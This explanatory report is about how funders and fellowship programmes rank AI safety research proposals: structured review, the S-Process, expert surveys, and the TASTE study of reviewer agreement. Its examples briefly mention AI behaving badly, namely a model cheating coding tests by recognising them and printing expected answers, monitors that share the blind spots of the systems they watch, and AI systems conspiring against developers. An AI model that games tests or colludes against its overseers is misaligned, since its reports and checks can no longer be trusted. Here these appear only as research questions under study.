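# Ranking AI safety research proposals by structured group review

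## What is a group ranking of AI safety proposals, and what would make it a good one?

A group ranking of AI safety proposals is a list of research plans, ordered from most to least worth carrying out, that combines the separate judgements of several researchers. AI safety research is work to understand, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose. Funders, fellowship programmes and laboratories have more plans than they can support, and they must choose before they know how any of them will turn out. Most of what we know about making such choices well comes from two older practices: peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers and grant applications, and expert elicitation, a family of methods for getting careful estimates from specialists.

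### The proposal and the decision

A proposal is a short plan for a piece of research, which its author writes before doing the work. It states the problem, the question, the approach and the expected result. Lengths vary. Applicants to the Alignment Project, a grant fund that the British government's AI Security Institute opened in 2025, had up to 500 words for the problem and 500 more for deliverables and timeline, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, a study in which AI safety researchers compared proposals, used texts of 200 to 250 words. An invented example, shorter still, might read:

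> *Do models that admit mistakes also admit cheating?*
> Problem: Developers train language models to admit errors in the code they write. Nobody knows whether these models also admit deliberate cheating, such as writing a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer.
> Question: Does training a model to admit honest mistakes make it more likely to report its own cheating?
> Approach: We would train a small model on 2,000 examples of admitted errors. We would then give it coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating, ask how it solved them, and compare its answers with those of a copy without this training.
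> Expected result: We would report how often each model confesses and advise whether developers need to train models separately to admit deliberate cheating.

We call this the confession proposal and compare it with a rival, a mathematical study of when an AI monitor will overlook the same things as the system it watches, given that the two share much of their training data. A reviewer is anyone who judges such proposals, whatever a programme calls them. A panel is a group of reviewers whose judgements are combined into one result, whether or not they meet.

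Grant-makers, fellowship programs and laboratories all need to rank research proposals. The AI Security Institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications and made 60 awards. Projects in the Anthropic Fellows Program, as Baig and colleagues describe it, last four months and occupy two fellows, each with $15,000 a month for computing, so a badly chosen project can use up a fellow's whole stay. Laboratories have to decide which experiment to run next. Anthropic describes its work on fixing misbehaviour in models as a slow loop of proposing a method, running the experiment and checking that the fix holds up elsewhere, with researchers' time as the bottleneck.

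A grant panel most needs to rank proposals accurately near the funding cutoff, but that may be where panels are least accurate. A review cited in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) suggests that peer reviewers can separate good proposals from flawed ones but have more trouble telling the best apart.

### Why nobody can look up the answer

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, people can verify success and experts reliably agree about it. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree over whether an output is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, most people can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down the rule. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically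 flawed, and the paper includes deciding which research directions deserve to continue among these.

Progress is harder to measure in safety research than in capabilities research. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, run it on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), adjust the training and try again. Safety researchers want to know whether a model will do harm once it is in use, but they cannot safely give it the chance to do serious harm to find out. They therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or small models with deliberately planted faults, and then argue about how relevant these are to harm in real use.

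Judging a safety proposal partly means forecasting what AI systems that do not yet exist will be like. A reviewer who favours the confession proposal, for example, is betting that the experiment will give a clear result, that a small model's conduct in a rigged coding test has some bearing on a large model's conduct at work, and that future models will still be the kind of system one can usefully question. Carrying out the project settles the first of these and leaves the other two about as uncertain as before.

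Carrying out both proposals and comparing the results would not be enough either. The confession study would produce two percentages and the monitor study a theorem, and which did more to prevent harm would depend on how AI develops and on what developers do with the results. Usually even this comparison is impossible, because the rejected proposal is never carried out.

Some safety ideas can be tested so quickly that researchers can try many of them, with less need to rank them in advance. For example, Anthropic built automated researchers that search the literature, propose a method for correcting one known failure in a model, train the model for about 30 minutes and measure the result on safety benchmarks. However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which covers ten such measurable failures, notes that its findings may not carry over to open-ended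 research and that its tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

For the rest, human judgement has to stand in for ground truth, the known right answer for checking other answers. Baig and colleagues say this of their own study and note a problem with it: the humans often disagree.

### Scores, comparisons and criteria

Reviewers can give absolute scores or comparative judgements. To give an absolute score, a reviewer rates one proposal on a fixed scale, without reference to the others. Baig and colleagues' study used a scale from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) through 3 (the level of a research trainee) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). To give a comparative judgement, a reviewer says that one proposal is better than another, or puts several in order. An ordering of *n* proposals contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. *Distill, Debate,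 Discover* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers ordered four AI-written research ideas at a time, with ties allowed, so each ordering yielded six pairs.

Scores are easy to convert into comparisons, since a proposal scored 4 ranks above one scored 2. But when a reviewer gives two proposals a 3 and still prefers one of them, the conversion loses that preference, so Baig and colleagues collected orderings alongside the scores. Comparisons can't be converted into scores without further information, because the best of three proposals may still be poor.

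In either form, a reviewer needs to know what "better" means. Three criteria are common in this field. Importance is how much it would matter if the research succeeded. Tractability is how likely a given amount of effort is to produce real progress. Novelty is how much the work would add to what people already know.

Reviewers can interpret loose definitions like these differently, so some organisers define their criteria more precisely. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of AI safety research, rather than single proposals, from 1 to 5. Experts rated an area's importance by how strongly they agreed that solving its core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm", defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. They rated its tractability by the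 extent to which another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Each area's score was its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

The budget and time period named in the question matter a great deal. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, for a product of about 13. Control mechanisms for untrusted models averaged only 4.00 for importance but 4.25 for tractability, and so ranked well ahead with a product of 17. If the question had mentioned $200 million and ten years, the order might have been reversed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their wording disadvantages slow and expensive research, and they chose it because funders make decisions of about that size. They are also right to ask readers to treat the ranking as one piece of evidence among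 many, since each of these averages comes from only four experts.

Reviewers need separate rules for judging novelty. Baig and colleagues told their reviewers to mark a proposal down if it added nothing to work already in a widely circulated public paper, and to ignore unpublished work they knew about. There was no rule for proposals to repeat an earlier study at larger scale or in a more realistic setting, so reviewers had to decide whether the repetition was worthwhile.

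The three criteria often conflict. The confession proposal is highly tractable, since two people could finish it in a few months, and moderately novel. The monitor proposal may matter more, because much safety planning relies on one AI system checking another, but it could easily end without a theorem. Reviewers who agree on all of this can still rank the two differently. Funders also add criteria to suit their own position. The AI Security Institute asked about relevance, feasibility and innovation, which correspond roughly to the usual three, and also whether anyone could act on the results and whether the team could deliver.

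### The stages of a structured review

In a structured review, the organiser fixes the steps beforehand. Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, recommend modelling journal review on the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Adapted to proposals, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose the reviewers. Expert elicitations mostly use between three and seven people. Marcoci and colleagues want them to differ in background, because the errors of people who think alike do not cancel out, and they warn that status and publication lists are unreliable guides to good judgement.
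2. Agree on the criteria. Everyone answers the same questions about every proposal.
3. Judge privately. Each reviewer records scores or an ordering, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's.
4. Discuss. Reviewers exchange their reasons. This is the moment to discover that somebody misread the method or did not know of an earlier study.
5. Revise. Each reviewer privately changes the judgement or leaves it alone. Nobody has to give way for the sake of consensus.
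6. Combine. The organiser applies an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the several judgements into one ranking. The rule can be very simple: for numerical estimates, *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes averaging the experts' lowest, best and highest values.
7. Decide. Someone with authority over the money or the staff turns the ranking into a choice, and may depart from it, for example because the top two proposals are nearly the same project.

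Reviewers judge the proposals privately before discussing them because groups defer to their senior and loudest members, and a reviewer who has already written down an opinion has a position to defend. The reviewers in *TASTE* followed much the same order, but held their discussions in pairs. Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from other settings, and that nobody had yet shown how far the benefits carry over to peer review.

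### Agreement, reliability and validity

The simplest check on a finished review is the agreement rate, the share of pairs of proposals on which two reviewers prefer the same one. If one reviewer orders four proposals A, B, C, D and another orders them B, A, D, C, they disagree on A and B and on C and D, but agree on the other four pairs, which gives 67%. The rate should be compared with 50%, because choosing by coin flip would match a reviewer's preference half the time. This holds when the organiser leaves ties out, as Baig and colleagues did. If a tie counts as a third possible answer, the chance level is different. With only a few proposals, high agreement can easily be due to chance. Two people who each ordered four proposals at random would agree on at least four of the six pairs 9 times in 24.

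Reviewers can have an agreement rate near 50% and still know something about which proposals are better. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability *p*, two reviewers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Reviewers who are right 70% of the time therefore agree on only 58% of pairs, and reviewers who are right 62% of the time agree on 53%. *TASTE* reports the same 53% rate before any discussion, which Baig and colleagues describe as about random choice.

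Reliability is the extent to which a second, independent set of reviewers would produce the same ranking. It depends on the panel's size as well as its members. On the same assumptions, if each reviewer is right 70% of the time, two single reviewers would agree on 58% of pairs, while two panels of five that decide by majority vote would agree on about 73%. Research on grants more often reports reliability as a correlation, where 1 means reviewers' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several studies that found values of around 0.2 for single reviewers, though it also cites one that modelled the review process differently and found 0.80.

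*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) retells an old experiment that illustrates low reliability in practice. Peters and Ceci took twelve articles that psychology journals had already printed, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented humble ones, and sent the articles back to the same journals. Nine reached a second review, and reviewers rejected eight of those. The change of affiliation makes the result harder to interpret, because prejudice may explain some of the inconsistency that looks like chance.

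Validity is how far the ranking matches what it is meant to measure, here the value of the finished research. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that validity requires some reliability. If two panels order the same proposals in unrelated ways, they cannot both be tracking value. But a reliable ranking can still be invalid. Suppose two panels of five, recruited separately, put the confession proposal above the monitor proposal by ten votes to none. Reliability on this pair could not be higher. But all ten reviewers assume that future models will be able to give a meaningful account of their own work. If developers then move to a design for which this is false, the confession study applies to nothing in use while the monitor theorem still holds, and all ten reviewers were wrong for the same reason. Adding ten more reviewers from the same circle would not have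 helped, because they would have made the same assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues use a real example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. A panel in the 1880s would have agreed strongly that the aether was worth studying. But the panel might also have backed Michelson and Morley, who were trying to detect the earth's motion through the aether, so a panel whose members all share a false belief can still make some good choices.

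Reviewers can also share a bias more ordinary than a mistaken theory. *Publishing Without Journals* reports that at a computer science conference in 2017, reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors and institutions significantly more than did reviewers of the same papers who could not. Two reviewers who share this bias will agree more often without judging the research any better. Some disagreement, on the other hand, is useful. *Registered report protocol*, which deals with grant review, points out that no reviewer has a complete overview of a field, and that reviewers with different expertise can be expected to see different things in an application.

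## Who ranks AI safety work today, and by what procedure?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to AI safety groups and other charities, mostly on behalf of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It lets each reviewer direct some of the money, rather than averaging their opinions when they disagree, and publishes its results in enough detail for outsiders to see what difference this makes. Fellowship programmes rank individual proposals, and the organisers of surveys and conferences have tried to set priorities for the whole field.

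### How the S-Process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its procedure the S-Process, where S stands for "simulation", and calls its reviewers recommenders. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the procedure together, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. A round takes six to eight months. The steps below combine the fund's 2023 description of the procedure with its results for late 2023 and its entry rules for 2026.

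1. Admit. An organisation's application doubles as a request for a speculation grant, which is money paid out before the round ends. Speculators, people whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund has chosen, approve or refuse the request. Approval guarantees the application a place in the round. A recommender can also add an application directly, but this is rare.
2. Appoint. The funders agree on the recommenders. There were six in late 2023 and twelve in each of the next two years.
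3. Value. Each recommender states a marginal value function for each application, which gives the worth of each further dollar to that applicant.
4. Simulate. An algorithm goes round the recommenders in turn and directs some money on behalf of each, always to the applicant where that recommender's function puts the highest value on the next dollar. This produces a draft table of grants.
5. Discuss and revise. The recommenders choose topics by approval voting, in which everyone may vote for as many topics as they like. They then change their functions and run the simulation again, until the last meeting ends.
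6. Delegate. The funder states value functions too, but for the recommenders. They express how much each further dollar is worth when a particular recommender directs it.
7. Decide. The funder makes final adjustments, and remains free to make grants that the process did not endorse. In 2023 Tallinn gave Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $1 million before the round was over. The process went on to recommend $223,000.

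A marginal value function gives a funder more information than an absolute score does. Suppose a recommender with $100,000 to direct thinks that the first dollar to a small theory group is worth 10, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $100,000. The first dollar to a large testing laboratory is worth only 6, but the value falls more slowly and reaches zero at $300,000. The algorithm gives the first $40,000 to the theory group, because until then the group's next dollar is worth more than 6. It then splits the remaining $60,000 so that the next dollar stays equally valuable in both places, with $10,000 going to the group and $50,000 to the laboratory. Each ends up with $50,000, and one more dollar would be worth 5 at either. A funder who knew only that the theory group ranked first might have given it the full $100,000.

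Most of the fund's grants are for the general support of an organisation or of one person's research programme. Recommenders therefore judge the team, its record and its bank balance as well as its plans, so the S-Process is similar to proposal review but not quite the same.

### Averaging and delegating

The fund's way of combining judgements can reverse the order that an average would give. This can happen when two recommenders consider three projects that cost the same and the fund has enough money for two.

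| Project | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A funder who ranks projects by their average score funds D first, with C and E tied for second. If the funder instead lets each recommender direct one grant, C and E are funded and D, which both recommenders think is decent, gets nothing.

The fund wants this result. It designed the S-Process to "generally favor funding things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and it warns readers that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Yet averaging looks better on the table's numbers. D and C have a combined value of 22 (16 to the first recommender and 6 to the second), while C and E have a combined value of 20 (10 to each). The argument for delegation therefore has to depend on something that is not in the table.

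A zero may mean "I can't tell". Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped build the fund's software, notes on the website of its own grant platform, Lightcone Commons, that many projects take specialist knowledge to evaluate. If the second recommender gave C a zero because she could not follow the mathematics, averaging it with a colleague's 10 counts her lack of knowledge as a low opinion. Without the uninformed zeros, C and E score 10 and D scores 6.

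Another is that the scale understates the best projects. Suppose the first recommender has an even chance of being right about C, and that C is worthless if he is wrong. If a project rated 10 is worth 10, C has an expected value of 5 and D is the better choice. If a project rated 10 is worth 30, C's expected value is 15. C becomes the better choice once a project rated 10 is worth more than 12. A funder should therefore favor projects that one recommender rates very highly if it believes that a handful of projects do most of the good, but not if it thinks projects differ only modestly.

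Delegation also removes one reason to exaggerate. Under averaging, the first recommender could triple all his numbers, which would raise C's average to 15 and D's to 12 and leave E's at 5, so his favourite, C, would win easily. Under delegation, tripling them would change nothing, because the algorithm only compares his values with one another.

It gives a recommender a different reason to hide his opinion, though. Suppose two recommenders both value a project F at 10, and each also has a favourite, worth 8 to its supporter and nothing to the other. The first to choose funds F, and the second funds her own favourite. If the first had hidden his liking for F, he could have spent his grant on his favourite and left her to pay for F. Lightcone Commons describes the same problem among charitable donors, who would all like to give last. The discussions may help, because a recommender hiding his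 opinion would have to keep quiet about a good project, or criticise it, in front of colleagues who know the field.

Relying on whoever is most excited also makes overestimation more likely. Suppose twelve recommenders judge a project whose true value is 5, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Their average estimate will usually fall within about 0.6 of the true value, but the highest estimate will be around 8.3. Auction economists call this the winner's curse, because the buyer tends to be whoever overvalued the item most. The S-Process limits this problem somewhat, because the enthusiast must prefer the project to everything else her share could fund, and the other eleven can point out her mistake before she commits the money.

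Funding harmful work is worse than wasting money, and some work called safety research may help developers build more dangerous systems. If the second recommender believes this of C and values it at −20, the average falls to −5 and a funder who uses averages will reject it. Under delegation, the first recommender can still fund C, and the second can only try to persuade him or the funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does let recommenders publicly disown a grant, and marks such grants with asterisks. No recommender disowned a grant in late 2023. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) has two asterisks beside a $119,000 recommendation for the Charter Cities Institute, and the following year at least two recommenders disowned a $667,000 recommendation for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio. Only the funder can stop payment of a disowned grant.

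### What the fund's rounds have produced

In 2024 the fund added a partial remedy for projects like D, called a synthetic mean recommender. This is a simulated panellist whose value functions are the average of everyone else's, weighted to give each person equal influence. In the example, D would win a third grant if there were money for one and the synthetic recommender allocated it. The synthetic recommender accounted for only $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in 2024, and about a tenth of the total in 2025.

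That later round also had two specialised tracks beside the main one. The Freedom Track looks for ways to use AI that strengthen people's freedom and avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track for ways to empower the disempowered. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives these totals:

| Group | Recommenders | Estimate beforehand | Recommended |
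|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic mean | none | none | $3.58 million |

The three tracks overlapped, since recommenders in each could evaluate every admitted application and often evaluated those from other tracks. A Freedom Track recommender directed about $4.7 million on average and a Fairness Track recommender $0.6 million, although the fund had expected the two tracks to spend the same amount. The funder's trust in particular people could explain the gap, and so could the recommenders' own functions, because a recommender who thinks most applicants need only small grants will leave money unspent.

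Of the 88 recommendations in the published table, 33 drew on only one of the three tracks and nine drew on all three. The Freedom Track accounted for 97% of the $1.61 million that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was to receive. The synthetic mean recommender allocated nothing to 57 of the 88, which account for about $16.8 million, nearly half the round. It allocates money alongside the other recommenders, who may already have given an organisation as much as it could use, so a zero doesn't show that the average recommender thought the money wasted.

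A few recommendations do look like Project D. The Centre for the Governance of AI got nothing from the Main Track, $7,000 from the Freedom Track and $318,000 from the Fairness Track, and then $431,000 from the synthetic mean. FAR AI, a research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the synthetic mean. Part of this may reflect matching terms more than the recommenders' opinions. Applicants in 2025 could ask for some of their money as a matching pledge, which the funder pays only as outside donations come in, and the algorithm gave them credit for the outside money. Both organisations chose the lowest matching rate, 25 cents for each dollar raised elsewhere, so FAR AI has to raise about $2.9 million from others to collect its full pledge of $719,000. An applicant can therefore move up the list by accepting harder terms, without changing its work.

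The speculation grants have a similar effect at the other end of the process. If the recommenders decide on more than the speculation grant, the fund pays the difference, and if they decide on less, the organisation keeps the full speculation grant. The Center for AI Safety, for example, kept the roughly $434,000 that speculators had already awarded it, although the round ended with a recommendation of $289,000.

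It is hard to tell from these results whether another dozen recommenders would have divided the money similarly. The fund warns applicants that recommenders change every round and may have different opinions of the same organisation. The recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rose from $54,000 in 2024 to thirty times as much in 2025. But the total budget also grew, matching pledges were new, and the institute's needs may have changed. To isolate the recommenders' effect, the fund would have to give two separate groups the same applications and budget.

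For 2026 the fund kept the three tracks and estimated that it would distribute $20–40 million in total. It planned to announce the main round's recommendations in September. It also set up separate rounds, with their own recommenders, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach projects that earlier rounds might have missed. Each separate round is expected to distribute $2–4 million. This decides part of the ranking in advance, because a recommender in the animal welfare round can choose between animal projects but cannot move the money to AI safety if they all seem weak.

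### The same method for other funders

Lightcone Commons now offers this kind of process to any donor. Its reviewers, called evaluators, read applications and argue with one another, and donors can consult the records of these debates before deciding whose recommendations to follow. Donors can also see where each evaluator would send the money without having to pay anything. Even when evaluators fail to convince each other, their debates may help a donor decide which of them to trust.

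When two donors want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one gives $3 million and the other $1 million, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 towards a $100,000 project. This removes much of the advantage of waiting for somebody else to pay, but a donor can still save money by not admitting interest in the project.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors allocate to them, or $20,000 on $1 million, for work that reviewers elsewhere often do unpaid. This rewards them for winning donors' confidence now, while the value of the grants may only become clear years later, if ever. A persuasive evaluator could therefore earn as much as one with good judgement for a long time. The field is also small, and those who build the tools apply for the money too. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, was among the larger recipients in the Survival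 and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, at $1.31 million.

Delegation can also produce combinations of funded projects that nobody would have chosen. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* asks organisations not to submit two projects that they could not both carry out, because different donors might each fund one. A panel that agreed on a single list would notice the conflict.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who was a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, is trying to model grant decisions and perhaps one day automate some of them. In *Open Thread 456* (October 2026), he asked readers who know AI safety and grant-making to put numerical weights on about 80 possible achievements in AI safety. With good weights, a reviewer would only have to estimate how far each proposal would advance each achievement, and could then compare unlike proposals by arithmetic.

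Alexander also wants some respondents to take the survey a second time and predict his answers, to separate real differences in outlook from the noise of picking numbers. Suppose one reader gives an achievement a weight of 5 and another gives it 50. If both predict that Alexander would say 20, they can evidently use the scale in the same way, and the gap between their own answers probably reflects what they believe. If they predict 5 and 50 for him too, the gap may come from how each of them handles numbers, how well they know him, or a habit of assuming that other people think as they do. The second survey can therefore separate outlook from noise only roughly.

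### Choosing single proposals

In the S-Process, recommenders make one overall judgement of the value of the next dollar of funding, and decide for themselves what makes it valuable. The Alignment Project uses named criteria, which make it easier for a rejected applicant to see what went wrong. However, someone then has to decide how a highly feasible project of modest relevance compares with a highly relevant project of modest feasibility.

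Fellowship programmes come closest to ranking proposals in this report's sense, since each fellow or pair of fellows takes on one project. Baig and colleagues describe a selection round that the Anthropic Fellows Program held in December 2025. Unknown to the reviewers, a language model had written two of the proposals, which finished 37th and last out of 74.

Planted entries are a useful check because reviewers who don't know where a proposal came from can't mark it down for its origin. If reviewers had ordered the list at random, the chance of one of the two coming last would have been 2 in 74, or just under 3%, so the bottom place probably reflects a real weakness in that proposal. The middle place is harder to interpret, because the model may have written one respectable proposal or the reviewers may have missed a poor one. In a random order, both entries would finish 37th or lower about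 a quarter of the time.

The check also does not test the part of the list that mattered most to the programme. A full order of 74 proposals contains 2,701 pairs, and only 145 of them include either of the two planted entries. The other 2,556 pairs compare one person's idea with another's, and we can't tell from the places of the planted entries whether the proposal in fifth place was better than the one in fifteenth. To test that, the organisers would have to plant entries that they had independent reason to think excellent, but the field lacks proposals known to be excellent.

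### Ranking whole research directions

Some groups have tried to rank areas of research before anybody writes a proposal. A funder can use such a ranking to decide what to ask for, and a reviewer can use it to judge how much a proposal's subject matters. O'Brien and colleagues ranked areas in a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Several areas near the top were ways of detecting dangers early, such as evaluations for deception or for the ability to help with biological and cyber attacks. Oversight of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, also ranked high.

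The ranking is fragile because as few as four experts rated some areas. If one of the four who judged control mechanisms for untrusted models had rated that area two points lower on both questions, the product of its average ratings would have dropped from 17 to about 13, level with access control. The survey is better at separating the top of the list from the bottom than at ordering areas with similar scores, of which there are many among the 105.

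Different experts rated different areas, so an area's rank also depends on how strict its raters were. If the four people who judged access control were strict, that lowered its rank regardless of its merits. The S-Process avoids this problem by comparing each recommender's values only with that recommender's other values, but this works only when each recommender reviews many of the applications.

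The experts did not discuss their ratings. This kept them from deferring to a famous colleague, but it also left misunderstandings uncorrected. Two experts might both give "multi-agent security" a 3 while one is thinking of fraud between shopping assistants and the other of AI systems that conspire against their developers. If they met, they would discover the difference within minutes.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, attended by about a hundred people from universities, companies and governments. The organisers circulated a draft, collected comments in writing and in person, and revised the text until it expressed what they took to be broad agreement. The 2025 text sorts research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use.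 It does not rank the areas or the topics within them. A second edition followed another meeting in May 2026.

A text agreed on in this way can be very informative about which topics belong on the list. The participants came from competing countries and companies, so their willingness to sign on to the same topics is evidence that work on them is unlikely to look partisan. Their agreement is weak evidence of how much anyone cares about the topics. Such lists tend to grow, because adding a topic takes the drafters only a sentence, while removing one may offend the person who works on it. A participant who thinks a topic is a waste of time has little reason to object, because nobody loses money when it is added.

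If C, D and E from the earlier example were research directions, the survey would rank D first with an average of 6, but the averages alone would not show that C and E each had a passionate supporter. The conference would certainly list D. It would also list C if the second person's zero meant indifference, but if the zero meant that she thought the work dangerous, it would probably leave C out or describe it in weaker terms. A funder with money for two of the three could use the survey to choose, though not very reliably. The same funder would learn from the conference text that all three were worth doing, but would still have to decide which two to fund.

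## How far do reviewers agree on which proposal is better?

AI safety researchers who judge proposals on their own agree with one another barely more often than chance. The closest measurement comes from *TASTE*, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026. They wanted to test AI models against human judgement, so they first measured how often the humans agreed.

### How TASTE collected its judgements

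Baig and colleagues began with 93 project plans by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute. They used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to infer a question that might have led to each plan, and added some questions of their own. In one question, a developer's defences keep scoring well on standard tests while new kinds of attack get through in real use, and the developer asks what research would help. The model then wrote 80 proposals per question, and several rounds of automated selection, with some human guidance, cut these to three. This left 135 proposals for 45 questions, or "prompts" as the study calls them.

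The reviewers were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. They came from the MATS research fellowship and the Constellation research centre. Four of them judged each prompt, so the average reviewer saw 18 prompts and 54 proposals.

Four reviewers each read the three proposals for a prompt side by side, scored them from 1 to 5 and ranked them. The instructions encouraged ties when choosing between proposals felt arbitrary. Each reviewer also rated their confidence once for the whole prompt, as weak, medium or strong. The reviewers then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and either revised their scores or kept them.

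Reviewers had 90 minutes to judge five prompts individually and 60 minutes to discuss them. The five prompts contained 15 proposals, so each proposal got about six minutes of reading and four of discussion. In six minutes, a reviewer of the confession proposal would have to understand the experiment, remember whether anyone had already done it, decide whether a small model's behaviour is evidence of how a large one would behave, and write a comment.

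Baig and colleagues then compared each reviewer with the two in the other pair, called held-out reviewers because they had not heard the discussion. Comparing discussion partners with each other would have proved little, because people who talk converge whether or not they have found a better answer. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement within grant panels rose from 0.08 to 0.67 after discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement between panels was −0.05.

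Suppose reviewer 1 ends up preferring proposal A to proposal B. The comparison counts as full agreement if both held-out reviewers also prefer A, and as half agreement if they split. If one of them calls the proposals equal, only the other's opinion counts. If both do, the comparison is excluded.

### Agreement before and after discussion

The table gives the agreement rate for proposals that answered the same prompt. The confidence shown is that of the reviewer under test, while the held-out reviewers could have any confidence.

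| Stated confidence | Before discussion | Comparisons | After discussion | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 109 | 46% | 91 |
| Medium | 49% | 149 | 42% | 136 |
| Strong | 59% | 70 | 68% | 58 |
| All | 53% | 328 | 49% | 285 |

Overall agreement fell by four points after discussion, which is well within what chance would produce on samples of this size. Agreement rose only among strong-confidence judgements. Baig and colleagues describe a gain of 15 points, from 53% for all reviewers before discussion to 68% for confident reviewers after it. Six of those points come from looking only at confident reviewers, and the other nine appear after discussion. If the 70 comparisons before discussion and the 58 after it were separate random samples, the true change behind those nine points could be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 26.

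Discussion could have produced the rise in two ways. A reviewer who learns that she misread a proposal can correct her score, which improves her judgement. She can also keep the score and lower her confidence from strong to medium, which moves a probable mistake from the strong row of the table to the medium row. If reviewers mostly did the second, agreement would rise in the strong row, fall in the others and stay about the same overall, which is close to what the table shows.

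Baig and colleagues also tested whether a second opinion alone helps a confident reviewer. They averaged each confident reviewer's original scores with those of the discussion partner, and the averages agreed with held-out reviewers on 57% of 44 comparisons, no better than before. They conclude that the discussion adds something that the separate scores lack. They may be right, but they used confidence ratings from before the discussion. The test therefore can't show whether reviewers improved their scores or only their sense of which scores to trust, though the latter would still be useful to a funder.

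It is also unclear what a strong confidence rating measures. The form asked for "topic confidence", so a strong rating may mainly mean that the reviewer knew the area, and Baig and colleagues recommend assigning future reviewers to narrower specialities. But *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian grant funders, found slightly more disagreement among reviewers picked for their expertise than among general panel members. Perhaps reviewers who say they know a topic differ from those whom a funder considers experts.

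### The selected pairs behind the 77% figure

The most quoted number from *TASTE* is a 77% agreement rate, measured on 92 pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues selected as clear cases. They kept a pair only if one reviewer reported strong confidence about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart.

Among proposals for the same prompt, this second condition raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but it left only 18 comparisons. To get more, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals from different prompts. Often no held-out reviewer had read both, so they drew one score for each proposal at random from the held-out reviewers who had read it, and checked which was higher. They describe the result as what would happen if a different person scored each proposal and the higher score won. This method mixes strict and lenient scorers, so it probably understates agreement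 a little. A stricter check uses only pairs in which the same held-out reviewer scored both proposals. It gives 83% but covers 50 of the 92 pairs.

The two conditions produced 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. A proposal that everyone dislikes can lose dozens of comparisons that all repeat much the same judgement. Baig and colleagues therefore capped each proposal at ten pairs, which left 92. The 77% comes from 85 of these, because the held-out scores tied on the other seven. When they chose at random which surplus pairs to drop, the rate ranged from 70% to 82%. Without the four most frequent proposals, it was about 70% on 52 pairs.

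A panel ranking all 135 proposals has to order 9,045 pairs, and the 92 pairs are about 1% of that total. It can't leave out pairs on which its members feel unsure or see only a small difference. The 53% and 49% in the bottom row of the table are therefore much better guides to how often panel members would agree across the full ranking. The 77% supports a narrower policy, in which a funder acts on large gaps reported by confident reviewers and treats most other differences as ties.

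### How firm the figures are

The 68% is based on 58 comparisons. If these were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from 56% to 80%. But three proposals make three pairs, and a reviewer who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C, so the third comparison adds no new information. Two reviewers who have just discussed a prompt may also share an opinion that is then counted twice. If the overlap made the 58 comparisons equivalent to only 29 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 51% and 85%. Baig and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for both kinds of overlap but not for one person judging many prompts.

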